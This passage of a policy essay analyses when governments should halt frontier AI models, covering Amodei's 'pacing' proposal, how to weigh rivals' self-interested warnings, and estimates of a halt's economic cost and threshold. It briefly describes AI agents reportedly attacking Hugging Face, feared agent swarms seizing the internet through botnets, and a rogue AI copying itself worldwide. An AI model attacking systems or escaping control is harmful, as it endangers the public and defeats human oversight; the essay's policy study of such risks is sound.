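Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei publicly rejected the accusation a week later and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. The text of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, is a better answer to the accusation than these assurances. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual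 revenue, which includes Anthropic and excludes almost every start-up. But a company just above that threshold would still find the duties harder to bear than Anthropic does.

Elon Musk had a more obvious conflict of interest in March 2023, when he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk had incorporated his own AI company earlier that month, and the pause would have held back OpenAI while leaving a newcomer free to train models up to GPT-4's level. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists, also signed, and neither was starting a rival to OpenAI. Musk's motive isn't evidence against their argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) objects to the argument itself, on the grounds that the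 models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from a pause.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published that essay on 12 September 2026 to argue that developers should now slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

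Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to that step alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He granted that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he objected that a company can't be trusted to restrain itself when restraint costs it money, and that evaluators have little power unless they are backed by government penalties.

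Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. The next day he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling a listing "ill-advised" given safety concerns. This may be less of a sacrifice than it seems, since International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that OpenAI's finance chief had already been telling staff to expect a listing in 2027 at the earliest.

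Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing. Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres at the time.

Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company had enough reason to be careful because it was liable for harm and users would abandon AI systems that ignored their instructions. He said in a post, quoted in Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, also saw little need for one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

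All five men had money at stake, but AI company employees also supported the case for a slowdown, and many of them would presumably earn more if their companies grew faster. More than 1,300 employees from every US frontier AI company signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to policy analysts Fist and Khan.

### Why interested advice loses detail

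Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser with a stake in the decision can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, the adviser knows something that the decision-maker doesn't know and can't check. The adviser faces no penalty for lying, which is why economists call this kind of advice cheap talk.

Suppose the danger from an AI model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants a response of the same size, from 0 (do nothing) to 1 (shut everything down). A rival company knows the true danger but always wants a response 0.1 stronger than the regulator does.

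If the regulator took exact figures at face value, the rival would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. Once the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the rival would add 0.2, and the regulator would soon learn nothing from the figures. The rival can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. After a report of "low", the regulator expects an average danger of 0.15 and responds at that level. After "high", it responds at 0.65. A rival that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so it has no preference between the reports. Below 0.3 it does better by reporting "low", and above 0.3 by reporting "high", so it has no reason to lie.

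The further apart the two sides' wishes are, the fewer grades of danger the adviser can credibly distinguish.

| How much stronger a response the rival wants | Most grades of danger it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so its report is worthless |

The rival's warning in the 0.1 case is true but vague, because "high" covers everything from a moderate problem to a catastrophe. The rival's reassurance is more precise, because "low" covers a much narrower range. Regulators should therefore take particular notice when a company says a competitor's model is safe.

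Evidence is the remedy because Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the regulator having only the rival's word. If the rival hands over a test that anyone can repeat, the regulator can measure the danger directly.

### Signals that cost something

When nobody can check a claim, an adviser can still support it with a costly signal, a sacrifice that someone who didn't believe the claim wouldn't make. Resigning from a well-paid job over safety is one example. Jacob Coxon did this at Anthropic shortly before Amodei's essay, warning that companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

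The September essay was a weak signal by this measure. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the US lead. If that is true, a company could support pacing without believing in the danger. Giving evaluators access is a bigger sacrifice, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who generally favours stronger safety measures, wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given all the access it had promised, partly because they wanted to protect trade secrets.

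By November Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The delay is a more convincing signal than the essay, because a competitor could use those weeks to get ahead. But Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, earlier that month. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic much.

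Karpf had proposed a harder test in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observing that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The company went ahead with the sale in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards better safety practices, which would be a sincere reason to raise money and stay ahead. But that reason would justify almost any profitable decision, so outsiders can learn little about Anthropic's sincerity from decisions that make it money.

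### Washington and Beijing

Governments suspect each other of using safety warnings in the same way. On 14 September President Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said when asked about Amodei's essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes both men.

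The American fear has some basis as a response to a long, one-sided pause in development. Amodei shares it, and rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger and that the US could manage the risk. But the fear is a poor argument against an emergency halt of one released model, because the developer can usually keep training the next one. The June order, for example, didn't forbid Anthropic from developing a successor.

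China's suspicion also had a basis in the essay itself. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted the US government to keep China from buying advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and to act against smugglers. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). That is a fair description of the proposed chip controls, which are meant to keep China behind, but it has no bearing on whether swarms of agents are dangerous. Chinese officials would have found Amodei's warning easier to accept if he had published it separately from the demand for chip controls.

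Chinese leaders also warn about AI. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, the senior security official Chen Yixin warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

Both governments may also be reacting to who is speaking. In a study from the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90% of people thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. That share fell to 80% when they attributed it to unnamed analysts and to 44% when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. Psychologists call it reactive devaluation when people think less of a proposal because an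 opponent made it.

Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Lee Ross tested the effect during the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). They showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israel had written, telling some that it came from their own government and others that it came from the Palestinians. The second group rated it less favourably.

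Participants in both experiments judged bargains. It can be sensible to like a bargain less when an opponent proposes it, because the opponent may know of a catch and will have to carry out its side of the deal. A warning about an AI model is a testable factual claim, so there is less excuse for judging it by its source. The experiments didn't measure how people respond to such claims, but they give officials a reason to have specialists examine the evidence before learning who supplied it.

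Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted by The Korea Times, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Xi called at the White House for AI development that is "always under human control", while Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. After the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

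The channel would let one government warn the other quickly, but the recipient would have little reason to trust a warning unless it included evidence the recipient could check. Americans are better able to check, because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models and test them without asking permission. Chinese researchers don't have access to the weights of Claude or of the models behind ChatGPT.

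### From "they benefit" to "it is false"

A warning or a reassurance can be true even when its author stands to gain from it. Amodei's company may gain if AI slows down, and Huang's may gain if it doesn't. If standing to gain made a claim false, both men would be wrong, but one of them must be right about whether AI needs to slow down.

A warning given without evidence proves less when its source stands to gain from a halt. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one week in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a rival who would profit calls for a halt in 90% of dangerous weeks and 60% of safe ones. Its call is only 1.5 times as likely in a dangerous week as in a safe one, so it raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to about 0.15%. A call from a disinterested observer as accurate as the detector in that example would raise it to 4.3%.

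The rival's call is nearly worthless as evidence, so a regulator who distrusts the caller should go back to the earlier estimate of 0.1%, but not below it. The call would be evidence of safety only if the rival raised the alarm more often in safe weeks than in dangerous ones.

If a rival supplies the exact instructions that make a model write working attack code, and an independent laboratory gets the same result, the fault exists whatever the rival's motive was. The motive is still a reason to ask what the rival left out. The rival may not have run the same test on its own models, or may have reported only the one alarming result out of hundreds of attempts. An accurate report can therefore still give officials no reason to single out the competitor.

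### Four checks on a rival's warning

An official should first ask a laboratory with no stake in the outcome to reproduce the finding. The official can withhold the caller's name, although specialists may guess it. Because AI models can answer the same request differently each time, the laboratory should repeat the test many times and report how often the fault appears. Company evaluators can help, but they shouldn't make the final judgment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in November that people should not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

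The laboratory should run the same test on competitors' models, including the caller's, at the same time. If they all have the fault, halting only one will mostly send its users to another system with the same fault, and may bring the caller new customers. Officials have to decide whether the shared fault is serious enough to halt every affected model. It may be more dangerous in the most capable model, as a US official argued about Mythos, but anyone who relies on that argument should have to show what danger the extra capability adds.

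Musk has suggested that competitors examine one another's models before release, according to Sharma. Competitors would have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and would get a chance to study a rival's product. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, proposes an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release. The two ideas would work better together, with competitors looking for faults and the standards body confirming them.

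Officials should also ask whether the rival would halt its own systems on the same terms, and get the answer in writing before anyone knows the test results. Alaga and Schuett set out a version of this rule for developers in *Coordinated pausing*. A company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Competition law may forbid companies from agreeing to this among themselves, so a government may have to impose the terms.

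A rival that calls for a halt but refuses to stop alone may still be right about the danger, since it would lose ground to companies that kept going. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days but wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. The gap could reflect the disadvantage of acting alone, or a preference for rules that slow competitors too. A rival's acceptance of equal terms also proves little if those terms would never affect it, as with Musk's new company in 2023.

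The caller should disclose its shareholdings, supply contracts, competing products and upcoming releases. Disclosure takes little time, but on its own it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Officials should therefore use a disclosure to decide what to test, rather than to guess at corrections to the caller's figures.

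## Estimating what a halt would cost

An official who trusts a warning still has to consider how much harm a halt would do. Nobody can calculate that precisely in an emergency, but a rough estimate made in advance would show whether the likely loss is closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. It would also keep officials from treating a decision to withdraw one model like a decision to shut down every model.

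### A method in five steps

1. Define the halt: which systems stop, in which countries, and for how long.
2. Find the work that depends on those systems. Only work that would stop or slow down counts, which is less than all the work in which somebody uses AI.
3. Subtract whatever older software, other models or people could take over at short notice.
4. Add knock-on failures, where one company's stoppage holds up others, including some that use no AI.
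5. Count harm to people separately from money.

Officials may not be able to control how long a halt lasts. Gruetzemacher warns that after a real loss of control, responders have to remove the threat before they lift the halt, or they will face it again. Even when the danger is narrower, it can take weeks to agree that a system is safe, as it did with Fable 5. Anyone planning a two-day halt should therefore also estimate the cost of a month-long one.

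Knock-on failures depend on how much slack a system has. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, because people have too little time or spare capacity to correct an error before it spreads. A factory with two weeks of parts in stock could survive a short halt with little trouble. One that relies on an AI agent to order each morning's parts might stop by lunchtime, and its customers might stop the next day.

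### The formula and an estimate for the United States

The first three steps give a simple formula:

daily cost = output per day × share of work that depends on the halted systems × share of that work that nothing else can take over

The United States produces about $31 trillion a year, or $85 billion a day. Suppose that 5% of its work depends on frontier models and that half of this work can't be done any other way. Halting all frontier models would then cost about $2.1 billion a day, or $15 billion a week. This estimate spreads output evenly over the year, so a halt on a working day would cost more and one on a Sunday less. It also leaves out knock-on failures and losses in other countries.

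Neither percentage is a measurement. The table gives the weekly cost for a range of values.

| Share of work that depends on AI | 20% not replaceable | 50% not replaceable | 80% not replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $6 billion | $15 billion | $24 billion |
| 15% | $18 billion | $45 billion | $71 billion |

The highest figure is 60 times the lowest, so officials need to know which part of the table is realistic.

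### How much work depends on AI

An estimate of what a halt would cost can start with surveys of how many firms use AI. In the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, the share of US businesses using it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Larger firms use AI more, which matters for the estimate because they produce more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

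Other counts are higher. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

A firm can use AI every day and still lose very little in a halt. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All the owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

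These figures make the estimate's 5% plausible. If the firms that employ 32% of workers depend on AI for about 15% of their output, the whole economy's dependence is about 5%. If they depend on it for only 3%, the economy's dependence is about 1%, as in the top row of the table. The bottom row is very unlikely today, because it would require every firm to resemble the Goldman Sachs sample and the fully integrated firms to produce nothing without AI.

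There is less evidence on how much of the work people could take back. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, so in most of these firms the people who used to do the work are probably still there. But PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 26% of small firms using AI had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid somebody off because of it. Skipping a hire was about four times as common as a layoff. A firm that used AI instead of hiring a bookkeeper has nobody to do the books when the AI stops, even if it has never laid anyone off.

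Half is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for a halt of about a week, but it could easily be off by 30 percentage points in either direction.

### The CrowdStrike outage

No country has lost all its frontier models, so the best check on the method is to compare its estimates with the cost of large digital failures. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The outage affected 125 of them.

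| Sector | Estimated loss | What the sector's exposure looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $1.94 billion | About three quarters of the companies had direct losses |
| Banking | $1.15 billion | About three quarters of the companies had direct losses |
| Airlines | $860 million | All six companies had direct losses |
| Manufacturing | $36 million | Losses were trivial across 130 companies |

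The six airlines lost the equivalent of 1.7 days of revenue, while the manufacturers, whose combined revenue was 18 times as large, lost less than six minutes' worth. A single national percentage would have been badly wrong for both, so an official using the formula should run it separately for each sector and add up the results, starting with sectors where a short interruption is expensive, such as health care and aviation.

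The $5.4 billion total suggests that losing an important digital service for a few days could realistically cost billions of dollars. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* notes that Parametrix counted only lost revenue and increased expenses at Fortune 500 companies, which leaves out small firms, other countries and most knock-on effects. Parametrix also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells insurance against such interruptions, and it published its figure only five days after the outage.

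Businesses would probably bear most of the cost of a halt. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and Gorelick (2024) reported that the insurance specialists Guy Carpenter and CyberCube also thought most of the damage was uninsured.

The CrowdStrike outage is an imperfect comparison for an AI halt. CrowdStrike's update disabled whole computers, and companies that relied on physical machines took longer to recover than those working in the cloud. After an AI halt, a hospital's computers would still turn on and its staff could still open patients' records, so the first day should cost less for the same number of affected companies. But CrowdStrike's customers could start repairs immediately, whereas a company that loses a model has to wait for officials to allow its use again.

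### Internet shutdowns and the NetBlocks tool

Governments have deliberately switched off the internet many times, often for political reasons, and researchers have tried to estimate the cost. The best-known method is NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, which lets anyone produce what the organisation calls "rough estimates". It builds on a Brookings Institution formula that combines the length of a shutdown, the size of the digital economy, the number of people with internet access, and a multiplier for effects on other businesses. The formula used here is similar but leaves out those effects. Top10VPN's *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $19.7B in 2025* (2026) takes its headline figure from the NetBlocks tool.

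Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, think NetBlocks' tool may overstate losses, because it is unclear whether it allows for other events that reduce output at the same time. They also point out that its data dated from 2021 at the latest and that no document clearly explains how it applies the formulas. All three work for the Internet Society, which offers a competing calculator, but anyone can check their point about the data's age in NetBlocks' changelog, which shows an update to 2020 data in November 2021.

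Tagat and colleagues' alternative has problems too. They compared 92 countries statistically and concluded that each extra day of shutdown costs $86.58 per person on average. In their data, countries that had shutdowns produced about $7,500 per person a year, or roughly $21 a day. A day without the internet would therefore cost about four days' output, which is possible only if the damage continues long after the connection returns. More likely, the figure includes some of the harm done by the protests and violence during which governments tend to impose shutdowns. The researchers adjust for several such factors but acknowledge that they can't directly establish cause.

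Anyone who tries to measure the cost of an AI halt afterwards will face the same difficulty. If officials halt a model during a cyberattack, businesses will lose money to both, and their accounts won't show how much they lost to each. Officials could reduce the problem by choosing a sample of firms beforehand and asking them each day of the halt which tasks had stopped for lack of AI.

### What AI outages can show

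Outages at AI companies are a limited guide to the effects of a halt because they usually end within hours and leave rival services running. The disruption they cause mainly reflects how easily people can postpone a task or open a different chatbot.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted much longer, but Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. Most of them lost the difference in quality between Fable 5 and the next best model, and had the trouble of switching. That difference could have been large for a security team that needed the strongest available model to find flaws before attackers did. The episode is therefore a reasonable guide to the losses from halting one model, but is of very little use for estimating the losses from halting them all.

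### Why a week costs more than seven days

The formula assigns the same cost to every day, which overstates the cost of a short halt. If a model goes offline for an afternoon, an accountant can finish the report the next day. After a week, the accountant has missed the deadline and has other reports waiting.

Suppose people can later make up 80% of the work lost in a one-day halt but none of the work lost in a one-week halt. The day then costs about $0.4 billion and the week $15 billion, 35 times as much. If knock-on failures add a quarter to the cost of a four-week halt, that halt costs $74 billion, five times as much as the week. These percentages are invented, but it is realistic for costs to grow faster than the length of the halt, because stocks run out, backlogs grow and customers stop waiting.

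The cost of each further day of a halt eventually falls as companies adapt by moving to other suppliers, rewriting their software and bringing back staff. If only one model is halted, most of this could happen within days, and the total cost might level off quickly. Adapting to a halt of every frontier model would take longer, because companies would have far fewer alternatives and training or hiring people takes months. The case for keeping a halt short is therefore strongest for the broadest halts.

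### Why last year's estimate will be too low

Dependence on AI is growing quickly. Federal Reserve (2026) explains that in November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, where it had previously asked only about producing goods or services, so the old and new figures are not comparable. Allen reports that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old wording. Under the new wording, it grew by 42% between November 2025 and early October 2026.

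If dependence grew by another 42%, the estimate would rise from $15 billion to $21 billion a week. If firms also stopped keeping people who could do the work, so that the share with no replacement rose from 50% to 60%, it would reach $25 billion. The two effects multiply, and both changes happen gradually enough for officials to overlook them.

Firms' stated plans can help predict how many businesses a halt would affect. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share in early October was slightly above 23%. A regulator could use these expectations to update its estimate of a halt's cost every six months, and treat the result as slightly low.

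### One model or all of them

Suppose 30% of the country's AI-dependent work, or 1.5% of all US work, depends on the single model in the running example. If competitors' models can take over 90% of that work, the halt costs about $0.9 billion a week.

| What stops | Share of US work that depends on it | Share that nothing else can take over | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5% | 50% | $15 billion |
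| One model, while rivals have spare capacity | 1.5% | 10% | $0.9 billion |
| One model, while rivals are overloaded | 1.5% | 50% | $4.5 billion |

Halting one model is about 17 times cheaper in the second row because less work depends on it and customers can move most of that work elsewhere. The developer loses its customers' fees, but its rivals gain them, so those fees are not a loss to the country as a whole.

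A halt costs less if customers can switch to another model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a government shutdown could interrupt a company's business unless it has a second model ready to take over immediately. A firm that has never tested its software with another model may need weeks to adapt it. Rival providers also need enough computing power to serve a sudden rush of new customers, and officials can ask them about their capacity before ordering a halt.

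Market share can be a poor guide to the damage a halt would do. CrowdStrike had about 15% of its market in 2023, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), yet its faulty update disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, including every airline on the list. A model with relatively few users could similarly be essential if those users include hospitals, banks or companies that supply software to many others.

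The detector gives about one false alarm a year, so halting the model for a week after every alarm would waste about $0.9 billion a year. If an attacker also forged alarms in 10% of safe weeks, there would be about six needless halts a year, costing roughly $5.5 billion. Applying the same rule to all frontier models would waste $15 billion a year even without an attacker. The next section covers how much danger would justify such a cost.

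### Harm that money doesn't measure

In a statement NetBlocks published when it launched its tool, Constance Bommelaer de Leusse of the Internet Society said that "we can’t quantify the human cost of switching off the Internet". The same problem applies to halting AI systems. If a halt forced a hospital to postpone a scan for a week, national output would barely change, but the delay could matter a great deal to the patient.

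Health care deserves attention because it had the largest losses in the CrowdStrike outage and already uses AI more than the average sector. Kent Applied reports that 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, up from 18.1% eleven months earlier. Officials also need to know what these businesses use AI for. A clinic that uses it to draft letters and one that uses it to check scans both count as users, but only the second might miss a tumour during a halt.

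A survey of firms would miss people who depend on AI in their personal lives. A blind person may use a chatbot to read medicine labels, and someone with a speech impairment may use one to make phone calls. It's hard to know whether suddenly losing ChatGPT would harm or help the hundreds of thousands of users who show signs of acute mental distress, since some conversations may be making them worse. A warning and a crisis line number would do some good in either case.

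The numbers could be large even if such dependence is rare. If one in 1,000 of the 700 million or more weekly users relied on AI for something important that they couldn't do another way, halting every system would leave at least 700,000 people without help. Nobody has established the real proportion.

Officials should record how many people would suffer this harm, what they would lose and for how long, without converting it into dollars. In a single total, a large saving for banks could hide a small number of deaths. Developers could keep a list of customers for whom an interruption might endanger life. Officials could then warn those customers first, or leave them connected to an older version if it doesn't share the danger.

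### Shutting down the internet

The most expensive halt that researchers have seriously examined is a shutdown of the global internet, which would stop far more than AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers it as one way the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. The aim would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading further or coordinating.

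Banks, traffic control, public safety, the armed forces and the control systems of power and water networks all use the internet. Vermeer concludes that an unprepared shutdown would do massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which functions failed and for how long. If half of US output depends on the internet and half of that has no substitute, the formula gives a loss of $21 billion a day, or about $150 billion a week. This estimate is probably far too low, because payments, deliveries and repairs would fail together and each would make the others harder to restore. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that existing shutdowns in places at war hamper aid workers and people looking for a safe route out, and a shutdown to halt AI would do the same.

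Shutting down the internet might not work. It has so many alternative routes that one government probably couldn't close them all, and a capable AI might find the ones left open. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from every infected system without using the internet. Vermeer therefore thinks existing technical tools are unlikely to solve the problem reliably. When the dangerous systems are in known places, a narrower step such as cutting power to a group of data centres would probably do less damage.

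Vermeer discusses another extreme option, disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and sets a condition that should apply to any halt on this scale. The action must damage the AI's ability to threaten people more than it damages people's ability to fight back. A government that cuts off its own engineers, hospitals and power stations could fail that test even if the danger is real.

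Preparation would reduce the damage from a halt. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening food supplies, medicine supplies and backup power, partly because a prolonged power cut could affect life-support equipment. Leaders would also be more willing to order a necessary halt if they knew the damage would be manageable. Most of these preparations would also be useful in an ordinary blackout or cyberattack, so governments can justify paying for them without first agreeing on how likely a loss of control is.

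## Setting the threshold when waiting may be irreversible

Once officials have rough estimates of the danger and the cost of a halt, they can compare the two. Suppose a danger has a probability p of being real and would cause a loss L. If nobody orders a halt, the expected loss is p × L. A halt costs C whether or not the danger is real, and it prevents only a share s of the loss, since some of the damage may already have happened and some may happen anyway. On average, a halt therefore does more good than harm when

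p × s × L > C

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the halt threshold, C / (s × L). Officials should halt when p exceeds this threshold.

In the running example, suppose the danger would cause a loss of $1 trillion and a halt would prevent half of it, or $500 billion. The regulator fears that other companies' models share the fault, so it would halt every frontier model for a week. This would cost the United States about $15 billion, as estimated in the last section. If losses in other countries add a third, the total is about $20 billion. The threshold is $20 billion divided by $500 billion, or 4%.

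After one alarm, the chance of danger is about 4.3%, which barely justifies a halt. The regulator would spend $20 billion to prevent an expected loss of $21.6 billion, for a net gain of about $1.6 billion. If real danger occurred in 1 week in 1,100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the halt would no longer be worth ordering, and nobody knows the base rate nearly well enough to tell those two rates apart.

A cheaper halt can be justified by much weaker evidence. The table uses the same $1 trillion loss and assumes that each halt would prevent half of it. It also raises each of the last section's estimates by a third to account for losses in other countries.

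| What stops | Cost | Halt threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One model for a week, while rivals have spare capacity | $1.2 billion | 0.24% |
| One model for a week, while rivals are overloaded | $6 billion | 1.2% |
| All frontier models for a week | $20 billion | 4% |
| All frontier models for four weeks | $99 billion | 20% |
| The internet for a week | At least $200 billion | At least 40% |

If the danger is limited to the model that set off the alarm, the regulator should halt that model after one alarm and leave the others running. The regulator still shouldn't halt the model in an ordinary week, when the chance of danger is 0.1%.

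How much of the damage a halt would prevent matters as much as the size of the damage. If halting all frontier models prevented only 5% of the damage, the threshold would rise from 4% to 40%.

The formula also treats a 4% chance of losing $1 trillion as equivalent to a certain loss of $40 billion. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid such a gamble, as they do when they buy insurance, and this is a reason to halt at a slightly lower probability. However, false alarms make later warnings less credible, which is a reason to wait for a slightly higher one.

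### Halting now or waiting a day

The regulator could leave the models running for a day to see whether a second, independent detector also sounds. Suppose a halt now would prevent 50% of the loss, but a halt after that delay would prevent only 40%.

Of every 1,000 first alarms, about 43 are real and 957 are false. The second detector would sound in 39 of the real cases and 19 of the false ones. A regulator that waited for it would order 58 halts instead of 1,000, but would miss four real dangers and act late on the other 39. On average, waiting is worth about $14.4 billion per alarm, roughly nine times as much as halting at once.

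| Share of the loss that a halt can still prevent after a day | Value of waiting for a second alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% (the delay does no harm) | $18.2 billion |
| 40% | $14.4 billion |
| 20% | $6.6 billion |
| 7% | $1.6 billion, the same as halting at once |

Halting at once is better only if a day's delay would cut the preventable share below about 7%. A danger would have to move very fast to do that, though an AI system about to copy itself to thousands of machines might.

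Waiting is pointless if the second detector mostly gives the same false alarms as the first. If it sounds in 90% of the first detector's false alarms, the chance of danger after a second alarm is 4.3%. By then, the delay has raised the threshold for a halt to 5%, because a halt can now prevent only 40% of the loss. A regulator that waited for this detector would never order a halt and would lose the small gain from acting at once.

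The regulator could also halt the models for one day and extend the halt only if the second detector sounds. Even if that day cost $3 billion, this plan would be worth about $15.4 billion, slightly more than leaving the models running. The advantage is probably larger, since people can make up much of a single day's lost work. But the second detector must work while the models are off, for example by searching stored logs. If it works only on models in use, it will stay silent whether or not the danger is real.

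### Option value

A one-day halt does well because the regulator can change its mind after learning more. The value of keeping a choice open in this way is called option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore.

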